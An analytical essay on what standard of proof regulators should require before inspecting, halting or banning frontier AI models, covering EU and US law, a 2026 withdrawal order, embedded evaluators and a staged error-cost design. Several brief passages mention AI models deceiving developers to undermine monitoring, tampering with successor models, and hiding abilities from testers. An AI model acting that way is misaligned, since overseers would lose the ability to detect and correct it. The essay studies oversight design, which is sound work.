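The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a set of stages. It presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but lets the developer argue that the model still poses no systemic risk. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts may alert the EU's AI Office if the panel has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.

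An alert doesn't itself restrict a model, so a low standard makes sense. It can lead the European Commission to demand information under Article 91 or evaluate the model under Article 92. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require measures to reduce that risk under Article 93. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled under the same article, but that clause doesn't set a separate level of proof. A developer that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

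The Act thus requires stronger grounds for ordering safeguards than for raising an alarm, much as the International Criminal Court requires more evidence for a trial than for an arrest. Oddly, the clause on withdrawal, the most drastic step, specifies the least about the evidence required.

California and New York require companies to report critical safety incidents. In both states these include a model deceiving its developer to undermine controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. That exclusion makes sense in a law about accidents, but a trigger body would often rely on evidence from such evaluations.

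New York's RAISE Act also set a standard of proof for the company. The version legislators passed in June 2025 gave a developer 72 hours to report a safety incident after learning facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that one had occurred. New York replaced the Act's text in March 2026, so that standard may not apply to the reporting duty that begins in January 2027. The deadline is still 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Perez points out that neither law lets officials stop a model after they receive a report.

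#### The survey of forty instruments

Perez examined forty laws, international agreements, technical standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible. Three of those seven, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, cover a system that is already running. Only the EU's withdrawal power applies to general-purpose models themselves.

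He also found that many rules have a "self-judging trigger", meaning the company decides whether the conditions for stopping apply to it. Businesses that use a high-risk AI system in the EU must suspend it if they have "reason to consider" that it presents a certain kind of risk, but the Act gives them no independent means of finding out whether it does. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice decide for themselves whether a model's risks are acceptable. Most companies in Stelling and colleagues' sample used phrases such as "may consider" about steps like pausing development, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision.

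A low standard of proof may achieve little under such rules. If a company must stop whenever it has "reason to consider" that there is a risk, but nobody else can see its evidence, it can avoid stopping by not looking very hard for signs of risk.

Perez recommends that governments be able to order an emergency interruption of an AI system when necessary to avert "serious, imminent harm". The order should give reasons, explain what would allow the system to restart, and expire after a short period unless officials show again that it is necessary. He also recommends that, when businesses that use a system provide credible evidence, officials be required to carry out an evaluation and issue a reasoned decision by a deadline.

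This proposal would work well for a runaway agent that is deleting a hospital's records. It is less suited to a capability threshold, because a model that could help someone make a weapon may not be about to harm anyone. Waiting until harm is "imminent" might be too late for the kind of risk that thresholds are meant to catch. The proposal also does not specify how sure officials must be that the harm is coming.

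### The June 2026 directive

The United States government has already forced a company to withdraw AI models, and it did so without publishing a finding. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, with filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employed. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

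According to Perez, the government cited a demonstrated method of getting past the safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding. The directive is unpublished. Anthropic answered that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

The two sides were partly arguing about different claims. A demonstration can prove that a way past the filters exists without proving that it gives people much dangerous help, or more than they could get elsewhere. Anthropic's objections concerned those further claims, and outsiders can't tell what evidence the government had for them. The government may have had good evidence that it needed to keep secret, but it could still have stated which threshold it thought the models had crossed and how confident it was.

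Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated method, and access returned in stages, ending with a worldwide release on 1 July. The filter fixed the problem the government had publicly identified. The fix doesn't show whether the original order was justified, because a company will usually fix a fault if that gets its product back on sale.

### Who would order a halt, and on what evidence

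During the dispute, Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law. Its chief executive later proposed one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which rejects a general pause and outlines five principles for legislation. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a model's release, or even its training and use inside a company, if the model presented an "unacceptable risk to the public". *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes this principle, including its call for a "well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. The passage doesn't specify how sure the government would have to be of the risk.

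TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) describes a draft bill from Anthropic that Politico obtained in October 2026. Under the bill, a federal judge in Washington would decide whether to stop a model's release, and no other part of the government could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would report a dangerous model to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, and the department would present the evidence to the judge. The model would need the potential to cause at least $1 billion in damage or to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control.

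These figures describe how bad the harm must be, not how likely it must be or how strong the evidence must be. A judge might be 95% sure that one model creates a 1% yearly risk of such a disaster, and 20% sure that another creates a 50% risk. Assuming the models otherwise pose no risk, the second is about ten times as likely to cause a disaster in a given year. But if the judge had to be more than 50% sure of a risk before blocking a model, only the first could be blocked. A workable law would need to specify both the level of risk and the certainty required.

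The central test in Scholefield and colleagues' treaty proposal also sets a level of risk but not how strong the evidence for it must be. Developers training models above a set amount of computing power would have to undergo audits. An international network of AI safety institutes could then pause development if the risks were "unacceptable".

| Proposal | Who decides | What would lead to a halt | Closest thing to a standard of proof |
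|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's November 2026 plan | Government | "Unacceptable risk to the public" | A "well-defined administrative process" |
| Anthropic's draft bill | A federal judge | Potential for harm above a fixed size | Evidence that the Commerce Department presents in court |
| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | A network of AI safety institutes | "Unacceptable" risks | Audits of models, security and governance |
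| Perez's emergency power | The agency overseeing the system | "Serious, imminent harm" | A reasoned order, open to prompt review |
| Scher and colleagues' agreement | A council led by the US and China | Training above a fixed amount of computation | Countries verify compliance "to their satisfaction" |

#### Counting computation instead

The last proposal in the table, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), avoids most questions about capability. It would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would count calculations and would not have to show that a model was dangerous.

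Engineers can estimate the number of calculations needed to train a model by multiplying its number of adjustable values by the number of text fragments in its training data, and then by six. A model with 70 billion values and 2 trillion fragments needs about 8.4 × 10²³ calculations, just under the ban's limit. A company cannot evade this test by having its model deliberately perform badly, because the estimate does not depend on performance.

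However, the count measures the danger only indirectly. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce particularly dangerous abilities, and they chose a low limit for that reason. By their estimates, DeepSeek-R1, a publicly available Chinese model, took about four times the permitted amount, so the limit would forbid training that has already happened without catastrophe. The limit could also become too loose. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given ability each year, then after three years developers could match the abilities of a model that now takes 10²⁴ calculations with an eighth as many.

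Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that regulators could correct for this by lowering the limit when capability tests show that a model matches the best earlier results with less computation. They think such tests are a poor main trigger for a pause because testers can't anticipate every danger. Adjusting the limit seems a better use for imperfect tests, since comparing two models on the same tasks is easier than proving that one is dangerous.

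Automatic waiting periods need even less proof. Stanton reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days after training each model before using it for research on making future models more capable. Nobody has to decide whether the model is dangerous before the wait begins. Amodei's proposed legal version might require a decision about the model's capabilities, since it would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities". Amodei explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that pacing of this kind does not mean halting training.

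A limit on computation also needs enforcement. Under Scher and colleagues' proposal, countries would rely on power-consumption data, intelligence reports, whistleblowers and inspections to detect secret training. The dispute would then be about what someone did, namely whether they had trained a forbidden model. An accused government could deny everything and turn inspectors away, and the council would have to decide how much evidence was enough.

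## Which of the reasons would carry over to AI threshold findings

Commissioners have given three reasons for accepting less proof than a court would: they can't compel evidence, they often can't enter the territory, and they aren't a court. Those commissioners were investigating atrocities, so applying their reasons to AI means arguing by analogy. How far the analogy holds depends mostly on a trigger body's powers and on what happens after it makes a finding.

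### Power to compel evidence

A trigger body is in much the same position as a commission if AI companies can refuse it access. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, as Ruberry reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

Other evaluators have had much better access, but only by invitation. In October 2026 Anthropic announced employee-like access for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it couldn't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it was commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. It wanted outsiders to examine the material and share evidence and conclusions about the risks.

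A Ukrainian news story by Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, describes the terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require cuts only in narrow categories that it defined in advance, such as customer data, privileged legal advice and details of its models' architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was cut.

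Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But a bank examiner can demand records and the bank can't ask her to leave, whereas METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it. A trigger body with the same access could hardly cite a lack of powers as a reason for using the "reasonable grounds" standard while that access lasted, but it would have a strong case for doing so if the company ended the access a week before an unwelcome finding.

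#### OpenAI's terms

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. The pilot OpenAI announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but judged that the terms didn't meet Altman's commitment.

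OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. Each gets the access that OpenAI thinks its task requires. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the lengths of two of the projects.

| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
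| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks |
| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | Mainly one large training run |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to ask for the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions. OpenAI can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

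This last rule resembles corroboration, except that the company under assessment can supply or withhold the second source. The equivalent in the village case would be a rule that the commission could publish a soldier's confession only if the army confirmed it or other evidence proved it. The right to report a refusal helps, because a refusal to confirm one particular statement is usually more informative than a general refusal to cooperate. Such a refusal still isn't proof, since OpenAI might be protecting a trade secret.

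#### Evidence that evaluators can see and readers can't

METR's first big assessment at Anthropic shows how limits on publication can keep evidence from readers. METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It also estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI's contribution to the research accounted for most of the acceleration. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

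Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, refused in a letter of 4 December, saying the missing information could speed up other AI developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off. Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December.

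None of this gives METR a reason to accept weaker evidence, because METR saw the evidence. The problem is that everyone else has to trust METR's judgement. The El Salvador commissioners had a similar problem with their secret witnesses, and it made them stricter about reliability. Letting somebody else check the full report in confidence, as Byrne's second request suggests, would be a better remedy than lowering the standard.

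#### When the law grants powers

The lack of investigative powers is a much weaker reason for using the "reasonable grounds" standard if a trigger body can demand documents and test models, as the European Commission can under the AI Act. Perez recommends that supervising authorities and independent evaluators have an enforceable right to the evidence on which a decision to stop would be based.

A court can order a company to hand over its files, but a gap would remain, because a court order can't make a model display its capabilities and the company may not know what they are.

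A trigger body, unlike any commission, could also control a permission that the other side wants. North Korea, for example, wanted nothing from its commission except an end to the inquiry. A learner who refuses to take a driving test doesn't get a licence, and the examiner doesn't have to find that he drives badly. Similarly, if companies needed a licence to release their most capable models, a regulator could withhold it when evidence was missing, without having to declare the model dangerous on weak evidence.

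### Access to models and logs

Investigators of an AI system need the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it behaves, as well as the versions the company uses internally and logs of what those versions have done. They usually don't need to cross a hostile border to get this evidence, and all of it could be nearby.

A trigger body that can use only the released version of a model doesn't have enough access, rather like a commission that may visit a prison's front office but not its cells. Outside evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. While only the company's staff are using a model, it might tamper with its successor.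 Much also depends on whether the company's monitors cover all the places where the model is running and on how staff respond to alarms, neither of which can be seen from the public version.

With good access, testers can improve their evidence by running more tests. Suppose they think there is a 40% chance that a model can do the practical work of making a virus more dangerous. Their next test would detect the ability 80% of the time if the model has it, and would wrongly report it 10% of the time if the model doesn't, perhaps because the problem was in the model's training data. If the model passes, the probability rises to 84%. If it fails, the probability falls to 13%, and a failure on a second, independent test of the same quality would lower it to 3%.

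Commissioners who are 40% sure that soldiers burned a village may have to make a finding with that level of confidence, because the evidence may never improve. AI testers have much less reason to decide immediately if they could learn more by keeping the model isolated and testing it again over two weeks. The second test is more useful if it is independent, because the same team using the same method will probably make the same mistake.

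Some threshold measurements can't be repeated. METR tried to measure how much AI had sped up research across Anthropic, but nobody can rerun the company's October without the AI. Despite having extensive access, METR found that much of the evidence it couldn't publish had several plausible interpretations, and both its researchers and Anthropic's remained quite uncertain. For a threshold like this, a trigger body has to reconstruct the past, much as a commission does, and depends on companies having kept their records. Requiring companies to preserve logs and old versions of models would help more than lowering the standard of proof.

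#### A secret project

A government that secretly trains a forbidden model and turns inspectors away would be the closest parallel to a UN inquiry. Scher and colleagues expect countries to try this, and much of their proposed treaty is about catching them. It would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. Member countries could use challenge inspections, in which inspectors demand access to a suspicious site.

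A violation could be quite small. By a rough calculation, a thousand H100s could reach the treaty's training limit of 10²⁴ calculations in about a month. They would cost around $31 million at the same price and use little more than a megawatt of electricity, as many ordinary factories do. Satellite images and power records might therefore show nothing odd, and the case could depend on a few defectors. Like refugees in a border camp, defectors might not represent the people who stayed.

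The inspectors could reason, as in *Corfu Channel*, that a government that controls a guarded site probably knows what is happening inside. If the government has signed a treaty that allows inspections, its refusal is stronger evidence than North Korea's blanket rejection of the commission investigating it, which was formed without its consent. But a government might refuse because the same site houses its missile programme. All this evidence concerns chips and buildings, so it could show that a country had trained a large model, but very little about what the model can do.

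As with commissions, lack of access explains why investigators are unsure, but it doesn't show that less certainty is enough. How much certainty is enough depends on the response. A 10% suspicion might justify demanding an inspection. But Scher and colleagues also list disrupting a project, if necessary, as a means of enforcement. A false accusation that led one nuclear power to sabotage another's data centre could be catastrophic, so the council would want to be very sure first. A mistaken finding by the chemical weapons inspectors in Syria risked only a wrongful loss of voting rights.

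### A finding that starts an inquiry and a finding that stops a model

The argument from a non-judicial mandate applies well to alerts. When the EU's scientific panel alerts the AI Office, officials can gather their own evidence and drop the matter if the panel was wrong. A false alarm takes up some staff time and may briefly lower the company's share price. Computation thresholds can serve the same purpose. Scholefield and colleagues cite a description of them as an "initial filter", which picks out models that deserve a closer look without establishing that any of them is dangerous.

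A dispute about Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows that a company can have good reason to warn about a threshold without being able to conclude that it has been crossed. The company publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a best estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

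METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks it "plausible" that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The two sides may not have disagreed much about the facts. If there was a 40% chance that the speed-up exceeded two, "not yet" was the better answer on the balance of probabilities, and "plausible" was also correct. They lacked an agreed standard of proof. An early warning ought to come before anyone is sure, so a plausible crossing should arguably trigger it, provided the warning leads only to more tests and better safeguards.

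The argument from mandate fails if the finding itself halts training or withdraws a model. Somebody else has to act on a commission's report and may notice a mistake first, whereas a halt takes effect at once. In the June 2026 episode, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites, Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Claude Fable 5 down. A court might later rule that such an order was wrong, but it couldn't give back the weeks the company had lost to its rivals. Calling the finding preliminary therefore doesn't put officials who order a halt in the position of an investigator who passes on a suspicion.

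### Whether to halt on weak evidence

A low standard for a halt needs a different defence, which is that missing a dangerous model could be far worse than stopping a harmless one. Perez describes an escalator accident in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026, in which a man fell at the bottom and the steps caught his shirt, which tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the stop button beside them before a transit worker did. He died ten days later. Perez points out that a sudden stop can also injure people, but it usually does so little harm that a rider should press the button on a fairly slim suspicion.

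Scher and colleagues make a much larger version of this argument. They write that many experts see around a 10% chance that future AI will cause human extinction. They point out that governments and industries routinely take strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and threaten far fewer lives, such as those from nuclear power.

That 10% is a probability about AI in general. It isn't the probability that a particular model has crossed a threshold, or that halting it would save anyone. To estimate the benefit of one halt, a trigger body would have to multiply at least three things: the chance that the model has the dangerous ability, the chance that this would lead to a catastrophe without a halt, and the chance that the halt would prevent it. With invented figures of 10%, 5% and 50%, the result is

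0.10 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.0025,

or one in 400. The halt is worth ordering if the catastrophe would be more than 400 times as bad as the halt. Extinction obviously would be, since the halt costs one company a few months' work.

The argument still holds after the correction, but it now seems to justify too many halts. If the chance that the model has the ability were 0.1% instead of 10%, the catastrophe would need to be 40,000 times as bad as the halt, and extinction would still be at least that bad. A trigger body that reasoned like this would halt almost every advanced model, whatever the test results were. Such a body is useful only if some models should go ahead, so someone who accepts the figures should probably argue for a general ban, as Scher and colleagues do, and not for a low standard of proof.

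#### What a needless halt costs

Opponents can answer that halts do more harm than the escalator suggests. Scher and colleagues concede that the far broader halt they propose would give up useful AI capabilities, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk leaking sensitive information during inspections. They also concede that it would open some new routes to authoritarian power, although they think the present course opens more.

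A halt that covers only one company or country also helps its rivals. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. The halt could then leave the same dangerous ability with a less careful company. Competitors might also abuse the procedure. With a threshold of 10%, a company could send regulators alarming but weak evidence about a rival's model and have a fair chance of stopping its release.

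The loss of trust may be the most serious harm, because it weakens later findings. If the models that a trigger body halts have on average a 25% chance of being dangerous, about three in four halts will be needless. Its officials could defend each halt by pointing to the harm a dangerous model could do if they missed it. After six or seven halts, though, companies would treat its findings as a nuisance and legislators might take away its powers, leaving it unable to halt a model that really was dangerous.

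The record so far contains many more cases in which people failed to stop a harmful AI system than cases in which they stopped a harmless one. Perez studied 1,213 incidents in which AI had done harm and found no stop in about 80% of them. Because the sample included only harmful incidents, the study could hardly have picked up an order that stopped a harmless system. It is good evidence that people often lack the authority or the technical means to stop AI, but it offers little evidence about how sure they should be before they do.

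Both sides have a point, and how much weight each deserves depends on how long the halt lasts. Stopping one model for a month costs its developer some sales, while forbidding it for two years may end the project and drive away the staff, so it makes little sense to use the same standard of proof for both.

### A design with three stages

A trigger body could instead raise its standard as its orders get more drastic, as the International Criminal Court does between an arrest and a conviction. The error-cost rule gives a threshold for each stage once somebody has decided how bad each mistake would be. These costs and time limits are invented:

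| Stage | Cost of a wrong finding to cost of a miss | Calculation | Threshold | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | 1 to 9 | 1 / (1 + 9) | 10% | 30 days |
| Short halt | 2 to 3 | 2 / (2 + 3) | 40% | 60 days |
| Long ban | 4 to 1 | 4 / (4 + 1) | 80% | One year |

An unnecessary inspection is a nuisance, but if a necessary one is missed, nobody checks the model. A short halt does real damage to the company, but without it a possibly dangerous model stays in use during further tests. A mistaken long ban, however, does more harm than a mistaken refusal to impose one. The company may lose most of the model's useful life, while a trigger body that declines to impose a ban can still require safeguards and inspect again later, which limits the harm.

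Anyone who thinks that no safeguard would hold should reject the 4-to-1 ratio. If missing a dangerous model would be nine times as bad as banning a harmless one, the threshold for the ban is also 10%. Under this design, people have to state that disagreement as a number others can dispute, though the design doesn't settle it.

The short halt would need a level of proof close to Wilkinson's illustrative figure for reasonable suspicion, and the long ban would need one close to his figure for overwhelming evidence. "Reasonable grounds" might be an adequate name for the standard for the halt, but it would be misleading at either of the other stages.

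#### A hundred models

A trigger body might look at 100 models that have done worryingly well on biology exams, each with a 15% chance of being able to help a novice make a weapon. This is above the 10% needed for an inspection, so it would inspect them all. If the inspectors' tests detect the ability in 80% of the models that have it and wrongly report it in 20% of those that don't, they would flag 12 of the 15 dangerous models and 17 of the 85 harmless ones. Each of the 29 flagged models would then be about 41% likely to be dangerous, just enough for a short halt.

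During the halt, a second team runs a slower and better test, which detects the ability in 90% of models that have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of models that lack it. A model that doesn't show the ability on this test is only 7% likely to have it and goes back into use. A model that does show it is 86% likely to have it, which is enough for the long ban.

| Outcome | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
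|---|---|---|
| Inspection finds nothing | 3 | 68 |
| Short halt, then release | 1.2 | 15.3 |
| Short halt, then long ban | 10.8 | 1.7 |

If the trigger body had banned all 29 models after the first test, it would have banned 17 harmless ones. Waiting for the second test avoids about 15 of those bans, but roughly one more dangerous model is released. The inspectors had already missed three, so about four of the 15 dangerous models end up in use.

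That number could easily be higher, because the calculation assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. A model that hides its ability from the first team may well hide it from the second.

#### Deadlines and review

Without a deadline, one stage can in effect become the next. If a company can't release a model during an inspection, and the inspection lasts eight months, officials have imposed a long halt on a 10% suspicion. A deadline also forces them to decide. A company might try to use up the time by withholding its logs until the last afternoon, so the deadline should be extended by as long as the company delayed.

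Someone other than the officials who ordered the halt should review it within days, because the halt is already causing harm. The reviewer has to know which threshold applied and see all the evidence. A judge who could read only the published parts of a report like METR's on Anthropic would have to take the conclusion on trust. The evidence can be kept from the company's competitors, but the order should at least state publicly which threshold the officials think the model has crossed and how sure they are.

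#### Lifting a halt

Perez found that none of the seven binding requirements in his survey fully specifies when a system may restart. Anthropic's new filter was a reasonable way to end the June dispute, but the company should have been able to find out on the first day what it had to do.

Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal to forbid the riskiest development "until adequate safety and control mechanisms become available". A workable version would have to specify what counts as adequate and who decides.

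A halt can end in at least two ways. New tests may bring the probability below 40%, or the company may add safeguards that reduce the harm of a miss without making the model less capable. If new filters cut that harm from 3 units to 1 and the harm of a needless halt stays at 2, the threshold rises from 40% to about 67%. The halt should then end for a model that is 55% likely to have the ability, although nobody has shown that it is harmless. The filters would need testing too, since a company will naturally be optimistic about its own.

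#### The burden of proof at renewal

After the sixty days, the evidence may be about as strong as before, at perhaps 45%. The trigger body then can't justify a long ban, and the company can't show that its model is safe. The error-cost rule seems to allow another short halt, since 45% is more than 40%. But six sixty-day halts would amount to almost a year's ban on half the proof required for a long ban. Officials should get one renewal at most. After that, they should have to reach 80% or end the halt, with whatever safeguards they can justify.

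The burden of proof at that renewal should normally fall on the trigger body. If it fell on the company, an inconclusive test would prolong the halt, and tests of AI are often inconclusive. But a company that has withheld models or logs should have to show why the halt should end, because otherwise it could get the halt lifted by hiding the evidence.

A long ban is different, because the trigger body has already shown that the model is very probably dangerous. At the end of the year, it's fair to ask the company for some evidence that things have changed. It might show that it has better safeguards, or that anyone can now download a model with the same ability, so banning this one achieves little. If the company produces such evidence, the trigger body should have to justify the ban again at 80%. Otherwise, the ban can continue for another year.

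METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report shows what the choice can mean in practice. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any of its less capable models, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support this. The report relied partly on a survey of how people used the model, but the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but it agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

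If such a model had been under a halt that Anthropic could end only by proving its case from its own report, the halt would have continued even though the model's reviewers thought the risk very low. If officials had needed to prove the danger to keep the halt in place, it would have ended, but Anthropic would have had less reason to improve its survey. A sensible compromise is to require the company to produce the evidence that only it can supply, and to let the trigger body use evidence from any source when it decides whether the halt should continue.
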